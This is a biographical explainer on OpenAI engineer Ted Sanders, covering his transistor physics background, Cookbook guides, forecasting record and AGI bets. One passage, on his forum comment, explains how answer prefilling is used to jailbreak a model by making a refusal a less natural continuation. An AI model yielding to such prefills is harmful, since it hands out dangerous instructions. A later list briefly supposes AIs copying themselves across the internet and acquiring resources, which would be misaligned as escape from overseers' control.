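# Ted Sanders: physics training, forecasting record and engineering work at OpenAI

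## Physics training and jobs before OpenAI

Ted Sanders is an applied physicist by training and a machine learning engineer at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His name comes up in arguments about AI timelines (how soon AI will be able to do most of what people do) because *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) put the chance at only 0.4%. They wrote it for an essay contest at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose judges had given figures between roughly 10% and 45%.

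The number depends on how the paper defines transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. Transformative AGI is a stricter standard, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable human tasks at human cost or less and is deployed at scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the system, a share of its training, and a robot body if the job needs one. They chose a generous figure, more than nine in ten workers earn, so that their argument would not depend on the exact price. Vehicles that replaced every professional driver would not meet the standard, nor would a machine with a person's full intelligence that cost too much to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to arrive eventually and thought an expensive or patchy version might well exist by 2043.

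Because the standard includes a price, the forecast depends on how much computation hardware can deliver per dollar and per joule, which is the subject Sanders studied first.

### From Stanford to Netflix

Most of the detail about his early career comes from the same paper, where each author describes his qualifications. Sanders writes that he did a PhD in applied physics at Stanford, working on semiconductor physics and on technologies that might get past a basic limit of the silicon transistor. He could then have joined Intel's research and development arm to work on future chips, though he does not say whether Intel had made him a formal offer. He went into management consulting instead, advising the chief executives of chip companies on which research to fund and how to arrange their supply chains.

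The paper doesn't name the consulting firm, but an instructor biography at Uplimit, an online course company, identifies it as Boston Consulting Group. The biography also lists work on recommendations at Netflix before he joined OpenAI.

Few dates are available for Sanders's career before OpenAI. Uplimit's biography credits him with 14 years of professional experience, but it is undated, so it can't be used to work out when he started. He worked at Netflix in May 2019 or later, since he mentioned the job in the present tense in a comment on a forum post from that month. By June 2023 he was describing himself as a research engineer at OpenAI.

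### The limit his doctorate addressed

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls how much current flows between two others, the source and the drain. The gate does this by raising or lowering an energy barrier in the electrons' path. At any temperature above absolute zero, electrons have a spread of energies and a few always have enough to cross the barrier, so a transistor leaks some current even when it is switched off. The share of electrons that can cross a barrier of height E falls off as exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

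The limit follows in two steps. A gate voltage V can lower the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so while the transistor is still turning on, the current grows at best as exp(qV/kT). For the current to rise tenfold, exp(qV/kT) has to equal 10, which gives

V = (kT/q) × ln 10.

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT/q is 0.0259 volts and ln 10 is 2.303. Their product is 0.0595 volts, or about 60 millivolts for each tenfold rise ("decade") in current. *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor* (2025) gives the same formula for the ideal value of this quantity, called the subthreshold swing. Actual transistors usually need somewhat more voltage per decade, because part of the gate voltage never reaches the barrier. *DC Cryogenic Modeling of Open-Source SkyWater 130 nm MOSFETs at 77 K* (2026) attributes the loss to stray capacitances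 in the depleted silicon under the gate, at defects on its surface, and between the channel and the source and drain.

If a chip designer wants a transistor's "on" current to be 100,000 times its "off" current, the current must rise by five factors of ten. At 60 millivolts each, that takes 0.3 of the roughly 0.7 volts that modern logic chips run at, and the transistor needs still more voltage to deliver the extra current that makes a circuit fast.

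This matters because the energy of a switching event is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. For decades chipmakers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistor, until leakage became a problem. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the switching threshold weakens the "on" current and slows the chip. Lowering the threshold as well restores the speed, but each 60-millivolt reduction multiplies the leakage by ten. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion transistors that all leak (count from the University of Tübingen's *H100* page).

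Since T is in the formula, cooling the chip should help. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the ideal swing is about 15 millivolts per decade, and at 4 K it is under 1. Real transistors stop following the formula well above 4 K. In *Cryogenic Subthreshold Swing Saturation in FD-SOI MOSFETs described with Band Broadening* (2019), Bohuslavskyi, Jansen and colleagues measured 28-nanometre transistors down to 4 K and found that the swing levels off at about 7 millivolts per decade, as if the device could get no colder than 35 K. They attribute this to a slight smearing of the edge of the silicon's energy band, with a tail of stray electron states about 3 thousandths of an electronvolt wide. If the supply voltage fell in step with the swing, switching would take roughly a seventieth of the energy. But even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to pump each joule of heat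 from 4 K back up to room temperature, which cancels the entire reduction.

### The alternatives he studied

Sanders describes five technologies as ways to beat the 60 millivolt limit: reversible, photonic, magnetic and quantum computing, and negative capacitance transistors. That description is loose, because only negative capacitance transistors change the switching slope itself. The other four change what carries the information or how the logic works.

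In a negative capacitance transistor, the gate includes a ferroelectric layer, whose internal polarisation can flip. Over part of its range, this layer amplifies the gate voltage V, which then lowers the barrier by more than qV, the usual assumed maximum. The electrons' thermal spread does not change. Purdue University (2017) traces the theory to a 2008 proposal by Supriyo Datta and Sayeef Salahuddin, then a doctoral student at Purdue. AIP Publishing describes a Purdue version whose ferroelectric layer is compatible with ordinary chip manufacturing.

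Magnetic computing stores or switches information with the orientation of magnets. Researchers at MIT replaced the silicon at the surface of a transistor with chromium sulfur bromide, a magnetic semiconductor whose crystals come in extremely thin sheets. They changed the material's electronic behaviour by flipping its magnetic state. The group had tried many other materials that failed, and the work is still laboratory research.

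Photonic computing uses light, which has no thermal barrier to leak over, but converting signals between light and electronics takes energy. Quantum computers use superposition and could bring large gains, but only on particular problems, so they are a poor substitute for a general-purpose switch. Reversible computing keeps enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards, which avoids a separate energy loss from erasing information.

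Sanders's list leaves out the tunnelling transistor, a well-known candidate in which electrons pass through the barrier by a quantum effect. *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor* gives it as the example of a device that can go below 60 millivolts at room temperature. His five are only examples, so he may have studied it too. Experiments in five such different fields would be a lot for one doctorate, and the list may describe what he compared more than what he built. He mentions no device, measurement or result of his own.

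### The H100 and the Landauer limit

The cost of erasing information has a floor, the Landauer limit: the least energy that must be given off as heat when one bit is erased. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 ends up in one known state, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics then requires at least kT ln 2 of heat to go somewhere else. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.)

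In 2023 Sanders posted a calculation comparing the energy use of Nvidia's H100 with the Landauer limit. He took a power of 700 watts and a speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 2 million electronvolts, per operation. This is about 10⁸ times the Landauer limit of 0.018 electronvolts.

The arithmetic is right, but it overstates the chip's speed on ordinary calculations. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, at up to 700 watts, but according to its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), that figure assumes sparsity and the speed is half as high without it. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero in models pruned to suit it, and the higher figure counts the skipped operations. On ordinary dense calculations, the H100 therefore uses about 4.4 million electronvolts per operation, and the ratio is nearer 2 × 10⁸. The difference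 hardly matters for an estimate in powers of ten. The 2043 paper uses the lower speed, about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, to calculate running costs.

Sanders himself noted a more important caveat, that it is unclear how many bits one operation erases. The Landauer limit applies to each erased bit, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes a large circuit that produces and discards many intermediate values. If one operation erased 1,000 bits, the minimum energy per operation would be 1,000 times higher and the dense ratio would fall from 2 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10⁵.

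Chipmakers can't easily achieve the full improvement that either ratio suggests. Lowering a chip's voltage from 0.7 volts to the 0.3 volts that a 100,000-fold current ratio requires cuts its switching energy by a factor of about five. The rest of the gap comes from the number of electrons each switch moves, the wires it has to charge, and the number of switches in each operation.

### Recommendations at Netflix

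A comment Sanders wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, is a small public record of his job at Netflix. He was replying to *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which Vendrov and Nixon posted on 7 May 2019. They argued that services such as Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Netflix tune their recommendations to things that are easy to count, such as clicks and time spent, which only weakly reflect what users care about. An aligned system, in their sense, would lean towards what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. They asked why recommender systems were not aligned already.

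Writing as TedSanders, he answered that he worked on the Netflix recommender and did not know what the question meant. He asked how anyone would measure alignment, and said that without a measure he could not tell whether anyone was making progress. He was certain that people preferred Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, and in that basic sense he thought the systems were already aligned.

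Random selection is a weak comparison, because someone can prefer good recommendations to random ones and still wish they had gone to bed two hours earlier. His demand for a measure is harder to dismiss, and in a follow-up comment he explained that one is difficult to get because stated and revealed preferences differ. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. Asking them more often does not help much, since only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, and controls for customising an app tend to fail because people don't use them. Vendrov and Nixon had noticed the same problem with customisation and concluded that systems should require less effort from users, yet one of their proposals was a monthly summary in which users would set their ideal split of viewing time.

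Sanders then argued that because Netflix makes its money from subscriptions, its incentive is to keep people subscribed, whether or not they watch more. He asked what one should conclude about what people truly wanted if recommendations built on their stated preferences made more of them cancel. In theory, he wrote, Netflix is misaligned with its customers only where their spending is misaligned with what they want.

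This point is fair for Netflix but weak for the industry as a whole. A subscription is a coarse signal, a yes or no once a month, and people keep paying out of habit. The argument also doesn't apply to services funded by advertising, where more viewing does mean more revenue. By Vendrov and Nixon's figures, people spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook, over a billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix, so the business he was defending accounted for about one hour in fifteen across the three. His doubts about the harm itself have held up better. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete damage from recommender systems was quite weak and speculative.

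Sanders is the only source for his doctorate and its subject, his decision not to work at Intel, and his advice to chief executives. He wrote that account to persuade contest judges that he knew his field. The name of the consulting firm comes from his Uplimit biography, and instructors normally supply such biographies themselves. Both the biography and his forum comments mention Netflix. He did not write the comments for a contest, but they are also his own account.

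## Work at OpenAI and the Cookbook guides

Sanders has the byline on *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, an OpenAI guide for software developers dated 16 December 2022. He was probably an employee by then, though the byline doesn't prove it, and he could have joined at any time after leaving Netflix.

Sanders's job title varies by source. The 2043 paper lists him as a research engineer and carries a disclaimer that nothing in it reflects OpenAI's beliefs. Uplimit calls him a machine learning engineer who works on making GPT more useful to people and runs the OpenAI Cookbook, the company's collection of example code. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists him as a "member of the technical staff", a title OpenAI gives to both engineers and researchers. All three titles could describe the same job, and none shows how senior he is.

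The *Ted Sanders* entry in LLM People, an unofficial directory, links him to the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI's 2023 account of that model, but doesn't specify what he did. It also lists robotics among his subjects, which neither his Uplimit biography nor his forum profile mentions. On its own, the link is weak evidence that he helped build GPT-4.

### Comments as an employee

The latest evidence of Sanders's position at OpenAI dates from October 2026. On his blog's OpenAI page, *482 posts tagged “openai”*, software developer Simon Willison quotes two of Sanders's comments and calls him "OpenAI's Ted Sanders". At least one of the comments comes from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

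In the first, Sanders assessed GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's new mid-priced model. He thought it was probably better at technical communication than the company's larger models, Sol and Astra. It was much faster than they were and about as good with images and at operating a computer, but a bit worse at most other things. He told subscribers that it was "not a bombshell release".

In the second comment, Sanders explained OpenAI's model names. He wrote that no ranking holds for every task, but that size accounts for much of the difference between models. Larger models are generally more reliable, recall more obscure facts and cost more per token (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one). From smallest to largest, the models are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. The prices Willison gives follow the same order, with a million tokens of input costing about 10 cents on GPT-6 Luna, $1 on GPT-6.1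 Terra, $2 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $10 on GPT-6 Astra. These prices are consistent with Sanders's account but don't confirm it, since a company can also charge more for a model because customers will pay more.

He had already spoken for OpenAI in August 2024, when he defended its thin release notes in a remark that Willison (2024) quoted. He wrote that training a model "can be more discovery than invention", that staff often did not know exactly what training would produce, and that they did not want to give false confidence with a shallow description.

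In an undated comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Sanders urged Anthropic, a rival AI company, to stop letting developers prefill answers. The comment appears in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*. Prefilling lets a developer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions can make the reply begin as if the model had already agreed, so that a refusal becomes a less natural continuation. Sanders wrote that OpenAI had disabled the feature for safety, although customers liked the control it gave them. He hoped that all the major providers would do the same, because each one that still allowed prefilling made the others more likely to abandon the restriction.

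Someone replied in defense of Anthropic's choice, arguing that its Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, would withstand prefilling. The disagreement is about whether a filter outside the model is reliable enough to make up for a weakness inside it. Sanders's comment shows that he knew the policy and the reason for it, but not that he helped make it.

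### The Cookbook

The OpenAI Cookbook is a public repository of code and guides for the OpenAI API, which lets other people's software send requests to the company's models. Most of the code is in Python. Early guides covered tasks such as staying under OpenAI's limits on request rates, searching documents by meaning, and training a customised model to sort text into categories.

Ecosyste.ms' *openai-cookbook*, a statistics page saved in July 2025, lists the Cookbook as more than three years old, so it began before July 2022. By July 2025, its GitHub repository had 65,533 stars and 10,887 forks, which are copies that users make to work on. Users star a repository to bookmark it, so the star count measures interest but leaves out readers who didn't star it.

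Ecosyste.ms also counts 746 commits (saved changes) by 257 authors. The site's "development distribution score" of 0.885 is one minus the most active author's share of the commits, so that author made 11.5% of them, or about 86. Running the Cookbook therefore can't have meant writing most of it.

As part of running the Cookbook, Sanders cut its front page from 653 lines to 70 in *Merge pull request #85 from openai/ted/various-updates-and-additions*. The old page was a tutorial on what language models are and how to instruct them. The new one was mainly an index linking to separate guides, including one on reliability and his own on tokens.

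### Room to reason

OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) explains why GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, could write fluent paragraphs but fail a child's arithmetic problem, which frustrated early users. The guide compares the model to a person. Few people can multiply 13 by 17 instantly, but with pen and paper they can add 130, 70 and 21 to get 221. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, with limited computation for each. If it has to answer in the very next token, it may guess. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can build on them, leaving less to work out at each token.

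The guide's example is a juggler with 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model answered 8 when asked how many blue golf balls there were. When the user added "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, the model wrote that half of 16 is 8 and that half of those 8 are blue, and correctly answered 4.

The first version of *Techniques to improve reliability* attributes these answers to text-davinci-002, while the current page attributes the same words to a later model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Someone probably changed the name without rerunning the example.

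The guide acknowledges that one puzzle can't show that the phrase works in general. Its main evidence is a study by Kojima and colleagues, in which neither Sanders nor OpenAI took part. They found that the phrase raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. It also helped with other multi-step reasoning but made no difference on simple arithmetic or common-sense questions.

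More generally, the guide explains that a model that fails on one prompt may still be able to do the task, and it describes other ways to get a better answer.

A user can also split a task into steps. In the guide's example, the model was given five clues from the board game Clue and could not work out whether Colonel Mustard was in the observatory with the candlestick. It answered correctly when told to check each clue for relevance, combine the relevant ones and only then choose an answer. Its reasoning still contained a mistake, which the guide does not mention. The model wrote that clues 3 and 5 both put the person with the candlestick in the observatory, but clue 3 is only that Mustard was alone there.

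Another method is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. Wei, Zhou and colleagues at Google used it to raise a model's score on grade-school mathematics from 18% to 57%. The 18% starting score matches the one for MultiArith, but the problems were different, so the two results don't show that a single phrase works better than worked examples. Examples also let the user set the format and length of the reasoning.

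Some of the methods need more than a better prompt:

- In STaR, a model writes explanations for a set of questions, and its developers keep those that lead to the right answer and train the model on them. For questions it got wrong, it tries again with the answer supplied. On a test of common-sense questions this scored 73%, against 60% for ordinary additional training and 37% for step-by-step prompting alone.
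- Selection-inference prompting alternates two requests, one to pick out relevant facts and one to draw a conclusion from them. A later version adds a model that decides when there is enough to answer. If it never finds enough, the user gets no answer, which is often better than an invented one.
- Least-to-most prompting has the model name a smaller problem to solve first, then adds the solution to the original question and repeats. The largest gain reported in *Techniques to improve reliability* was from 16% to 99.7%, on tasks that need long chains of reasoning.
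- A developer can also generate many answers and have a model choose the best.

OpenAI has since archived the guide. Its newer models reason before they answer without a special prompt, because OpenAI trains them to do so. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the company began this training in about 2023 or 2024, probably using reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can grade. GPT-6 Astra has reasoning levels from low to max, and Willison notes in *480 posts tagged “openai”* that it has no setting that turns reasoning off.

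### Counting tokens

Before a model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. In the token guide, Sanders demonstrates OpenAI's tokenizer, tiktoken, on the phrase "tiktoken is great!". The encoding (the set of rules for cutting up text) that GPT-4 used splits the phrase into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is in the same token as the word that follows it.

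Developers need to count tokens for two reasons. Each model accepts a limited number at once, about 4,000 for one of the better GPT-3 models, so developers have to split longer documents. OpenAI also charges by the token. At GPT-6.1 Terra's October 2026 prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.45 cents, and a million such exchanges cost $4,500.

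The number of tokens depends on the language and the encoding, so counting words would not give the same result. The guide compares GPT-4's encoding with older ones. The nine-character Japanese phrase for "happy birthday" fell from 14 tokens to 9, while "2 + 2 = 4" rose from 5 to 7.

Conversations need extra tokens to mark where each message starts and who wrote it. The guide includes a function that estimates the total. For a sample conversation of six messages, it gave 129 tokens on most of the models tested, the same number OpenAI's system counted. At least 25 of those tokens were formatting. The guide warns that the method may change from model to model.

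The guide's list of models is now out of date, but tiktoken is still in use. Willison built his own token counter on it and updated the tool in October 2026 for GPT-5 and GPT-6.

### Who wrote the guides

OpenAI's site credits the token guide to Sanders alone. Another engineer, de Avila Belbute Peres, committed a draft to the repository, in a commit named *Write initial draft*, with the same title and much of the same text. De Avila Belbute Peres most likely copied Sanders's guide as a starting point for "Embedding long texts", a separate recipe listed on the Cookbook's front page. The draft refers to January 2023, a month after the date on Sanders's guide, and includes code that the guide lacks. This code cuts a long text into chunks, turns each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and averages the results.

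Sanders has the byline, but he may not have written all of the current text. The page is dated December 2022 but includes GPT-4 and other models that OpenAI released in 2023, so someone revised it. The function for counting tokens in conversations must have been added later, and Sanders may or may not have written it.

The reliability guide has no byline on OpenAI's site. Sanders linked to it from the front page he reorganised, which shows that he maintained the collection it belongs to. He may well have written the guide, but only the token guide can be confidently attributed to him.

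That guide is good technical writing. It starts with the two reasons a developer would care and gives code that runs. It also warns that turning tokens back into text one at a time can garble it, because a single token can hold part of a character. A beginner would not foresee this problem. Writing the guide took close practical knowledge of how the models handle text and where users go wrong.

Writing the Cookbook guides did not require experience in training models or making them safe. The results in the reliability guide come from other people's papers, so it would not show such experience even if Sanders wrote all of it. He may have done research on training or safety inside OpenAI, but guides for customers would not be expected to include it.

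## Forecasting contests, dated predictions and bets

Sanders cited his forecasting competition results to the Open Philanthropy judges as evidence that he could estimate probabilities well. The strength of this evidence depends on how the competitions score forecasters.

A good forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 30% of the events they call 30% likely should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and it takes hundreds for very unlikely events, because someone who gives each of 250 events a 0.4% chance should expect only one to happen.

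Sanders won a top prize in SciCast, a prediction market on science and technology. In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. SciCast used the logarithmic market scoring rule (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015, *SciCast*). Under this rule, a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from p to x receives b × ln(x/p) points if that outcome occurs, where b sets the size of the stakes.

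Suppose b is 100 and a trader moves an event's probability from 50% to 70%. If the event happens, the trader gains 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 33.6 points. If it doesn't, the trader loses 51.1 points, because the trader moved "no" from 50% to 30% and 100 × ln(0.3/0.5) is −51.1.

Under this rule, a trader does best on average by moving the price to the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60% and moves the price from 50% to 60% can expect to gain 2 points. Moving it to 70% instead would give an expected loss of about 0.2 points. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each trader as in effect paying the previous trader's score. A second trader who moves the price from 70% back to 50% loses 33.6 points if the event happens and gains 51.1 if it doesn't.

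A trader therefore earns points only by disagreeing with the price and being right, so a perfectly calibrated person who agreed with every price would score zero. Points also add up across questions, so a high rank partly reflects hours spent looking for mistaken prices, though it is still evidence of skill. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared markets with polls, in which people state probabilities directly, and found the two equally good at identifying elite forecasters. It also found that small elite crowds forecast better than larger, less select ones.

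### The contest results

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten results for Sanders.

| Contest | Result | Field |
|---|---|---|
| SciCast accuracy contest | 15th | about 10,000 sign-ups |
| SciCast conditional contest | 4th | not given |
| Hypermind, US nominal GDP, 2014 | 1st | about 1,000 |
| DAGGRE, geopolitics | 9th | not given |
| DAGGRE workshop | 2nd | about 50 |
| Stanford machine learning course | 1st | 73 |
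| "Let's invent tomorrow", private banking | 2nd | about 100 |
| LG Display | 3rd | over 100 |
| Replication Markets | 30th, about $1,000 | not given |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | about $4,200 | not given |

The Stanford result doesn't belong with the others. Students trained AI models to predict data that had already been collected, as Sanders acknowledges in a footnote.

SciCast's organisers and funder confirm the size of its field. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that paid for the market, reports more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions in its summary, *ForeST*. Sanders notes that most people who signed up did not stay active. Laskey and colleagues report about 200 forecasts a day, or one for every 50 users. Before the launch, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, had planned for about 3,000 users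 a month. Even in a field of 3,000, 15th place would be in the top 0.5%.

The prize money also fits Sanders's account. According to *SciCast Pays Huge*, an announcement of the contest, the 15 most accurate participants between 7 November and 6 March would each receive a $2,250 gift card, and the next 135 would each receive $225. Sanders reports winning about $2,500, and the extra could have come from one of SciCast's earlier paid contests. The announcement doesn't name the winners, and because all 15 received the same top prize, his "15 out of 10,000" could mean either his own rank or the number of top-prize winners.

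The organisers ranked traders by "expected and realized points", valuing positions on unresolved questions at the market's current probability. Sanders recalled that most questions ran for months or years, so many must still have been open when the four-month contest ended. On those questions, a trader could do well by adopting a view before the crowd did, even if the crowd turned out to be wrong.

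The questions he remembered included the efficiency of a new type of solar cell, the date of Amazon's first drone deliveries, and how far a paraplegic person in a robotic exoskeleton would kick the ball at the opening of the Brazil World Cup. Laskey and colleagues show a drone question with a deadline at the end of 2017. This is closer to forecasting AI than anything else in the table, though over a much shorter period than the 2043 paper's 20 years.

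SciCast also let people forecast one event assuming another would happen. A trader could raise the estimated chance of drone deliveries given that regulators approved them, and the market would cancel the trade if the regulators refused. Sanders's 4th place was in a contest for these conditional forecasts, which the 2043 paper also relies on.

His first place at Hypermind is less impressive than it looks. The market was on nominal GDP, the value of a country's output before adjusting for inflation. *Another NGDP futures market* describes a contract on US growth in the third quarter of 2014, with the official figure due on 30 October. Traders used play money, and the best received gift certificates. *The Gabe Newell funded Hypermind NGDP market is up and running* lists the next contracts, which began with the fourth quarter, whose figure would not come out until 2015. A 2014 ranking may therefore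 depend on a single question, where one bold and lucky trade can be enough to win.

The number of participants is also uncertain. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that helped set up a Hypermind market on nominal GDP, counted 362 participants in that market. That is about a third of the number Sanders gives, but he may have won a different market.

DAGGRE was an earlier market on foreign events with the same funder as SciCast. According to Hanson and colleagues, it ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month. It paid people for taking part but not for accuracy, so some of Sanders's competitors may not have tried very hard.

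Sanders chose which results to list, and none of them are bad. A person of average ability who entered 20 contests with 100 people in each should expect one top-five finish by luck. But luck is a poor explanation for the whole table, especially for SciCast. When a critic of the 2043 paper asked about the record, Sanders advised against giving it much weight and called it "mostly a mix of common sense, time invested, and luck". He thought it did show that he could tell something 3% likely from something 30% likely. That claim is reasonable, but much weaker than claiming to be able to tell 0.4% from 4%.

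### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity and nearer-term questions on subjects such as AI. Sanders describes it as a hybrid of forecasting and persuasion, so his $4,200 was not purely a prize for accuracy. The organisers told him informally that he had ranked well.

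He recused himself from the question on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of AI models' knowledge in 57 subjects. Anyone with access to unreleased models had good reason to avoid that question, though his own reason may have been different.

As a group, the participants underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the near-term questions in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on MMLU. These averages don't show how Sanders did, but they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that good general forecasters will also forecast AI well.

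Sanders also took part in a debate between people sceptical of existential risk from AI and people worried about it. He was one of two subject experts on the sceptical side, and the others on that side were superforecasters. He argued that the burden of proof was on the worried side, because no technology had ever come close to wiping out humanity and anyone who predicted that one soon would needed a convincing model of what had changed. Precedent would have been little help in predicting the Olympiad result, though it is a sensible starting point.

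### Self-driving cars

Sanders's forecasts about self-driving cars are easier to check. In about 2018 he predicted that:

- self-driving was solvable (100%);
- self-driving cars would not be on sale by 2025 (90%);
- they would appear as taxis years before individuals could buy them (90%);
- they would spread slowly, one city at a time, starting in the United States.

In 2023 he judged all four correct, which was early for a forecast about 2025, but they have held up since. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and buyers still can't get a car that drives itself everywhere without supervision. The critic who had asked about his record had been less cautious and less accurate. In 2017 that critic's middle estimate was that people would be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, when the actual number was one at most.

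Four forecasts are too few to measure calibration. Forecasting 100% is unwise because, under the logarithmic rule, a trader who did so and was wrong would lose an unlimited number of points.

Sanders made further predictions in 2023. He gave a 75% chance that in 2030 a tourist would still drive better in an unfamiliar American city than a self-driving car would. He also set out how progress by 2030 should change his views on AGI:

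- Taxis that still struggled with crowded car parks and rare situations would make him more doubtful.
- Wide use in the United States, with few driverless taxis elsewhere and few privately owned self-driving cars, would match what he already expected.
- Cars that outdid people on many measures, and not just on crashes, would make him more optimistic.
- Rapid expansion into every country would be a large surprise.

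The evidence at the end of 2026 is mixed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that November, California took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. In 2023, Sanders had described a similar situation that self-driving cars could not handle, a firefighter directing traffic around a burning car. By his own tests, Waymo's progress so far is roughly what he expected.

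He also wrote a set of predictions about the year 2050 in about 2016, which will take decades to judge.

### What AI will not do by 2030

In 2023 Sanders posted a list "for posterity" of things he predicted the world would not have by 2030. It includes AI drivers that work in any country, an AI that can get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it, and an AI that does all of the job he had at OpenAI at the time. It also includes AI swimming instructors, shop workers, managers and chief executives running their own companies, an AI that cleans his home, and AIs that copy themselves across the internet and acquire resources.

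He gave no probabilities, so the list can't show whether he is well calibrated. Several items are also too vague to judge. A self-checkout machine does part of a shop worker's job, and a company could call a program a manager. His examples of cleaning were "laundry, dishwashing, vacuuming, and/or wiping", and robots had been vacuuming for years, though he presumably meant a robot that could do housework in general.

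The driving prediction is clear enough to check, and it has held so far. Waymo serves particular cities, which falls far short of being able to drive in any country.

His forecast is most likely to be wrong about his own 2023 job. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so OpenAI can't yet hand all of an engineer's work to its agents. But it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a system that good might well be able to do what Sanders did in 2023. Because his forecast is about "all" of the job, he would still be right if there were a single duty that AI couldn't perform.

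Another test Sanders proposed, whether GPT-5 or GPT-6 would automate most remote work, can already be judged. Neither model has done so. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, from the GPT-6 family, averaged 65% when Epoch's staff graded its work against that standard.

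Epoch's tasks are a small and demanding sample of remote work, and models may do better at routine office jobs. But automating most remote work would require models to finish whole jobs reliably, and OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Sanders's doubts about GPT-5 and GPT-6 were justified, but a success rate that doubles in seven months gives little support for the same doubts about the next generation.

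### The bet with Matthew Barnett

In 2023 Sanders bet against Matthew Barnett, who thought there was a decent chance that AGI would greatly speed up economic growth by 2043. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduces the main terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, either real gross world product (the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces) or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in any single year. Otherwise, Sanders wins.

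The threshold is a rise of at least 30%, about ten times the world economy's usual annual growth. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count until output passes its old high.

Sanders staked $4,000 and Barnett $1,000, but they converted both stakes into shares of VOO, a fund that tracks large American companies, at its closing price on 1 July 2023. The loser pays whatever his stake in shares is worth when the bet ends. Caplan, who made a similar bet with Barnett, explains that a fixed dollar sum would be trivial in a world where Barnett had won.

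Sanders stands to lose $4,000 or win $1,000 in 2023 money, so he would break even on average if his chance of losing were 20%. The bet is therefore good evidence that he puts the chance below 20%, but not of how far below. He would expect to gain $950 if the chance were 1%, and $250 if it were 15%.

Caplan took the same odds, with $2,000 against $500, but left out the energy condition. Barnett argues that companies can copy AI workers far faster than people can raise children, so the workforce could grow very quickly and improve itself. Caplan replies that shortages, distribution and especially politics would hold growth back. He asks how output could more than double in a year when building permits can take a decade. His point about permits is a good one, but Barnett needs growth of only a little over 30% to win, far less than a doubling.

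The bet also covers a different event from transformative AGI. Sanders could win it and still be wrong about transformative AGI if regulation or shortages kept growth below 30% after AI had learned to do nearly every job cheaply, or if a system deployed in late 2042 came too late to affect a full year's figures. He could also lose the bet despite being right about transformative AGI, if a rush to build data centres and factories raised energy use by more than 30% in a year before AI could do most physical work.

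## How his background fed into the 2043 paper

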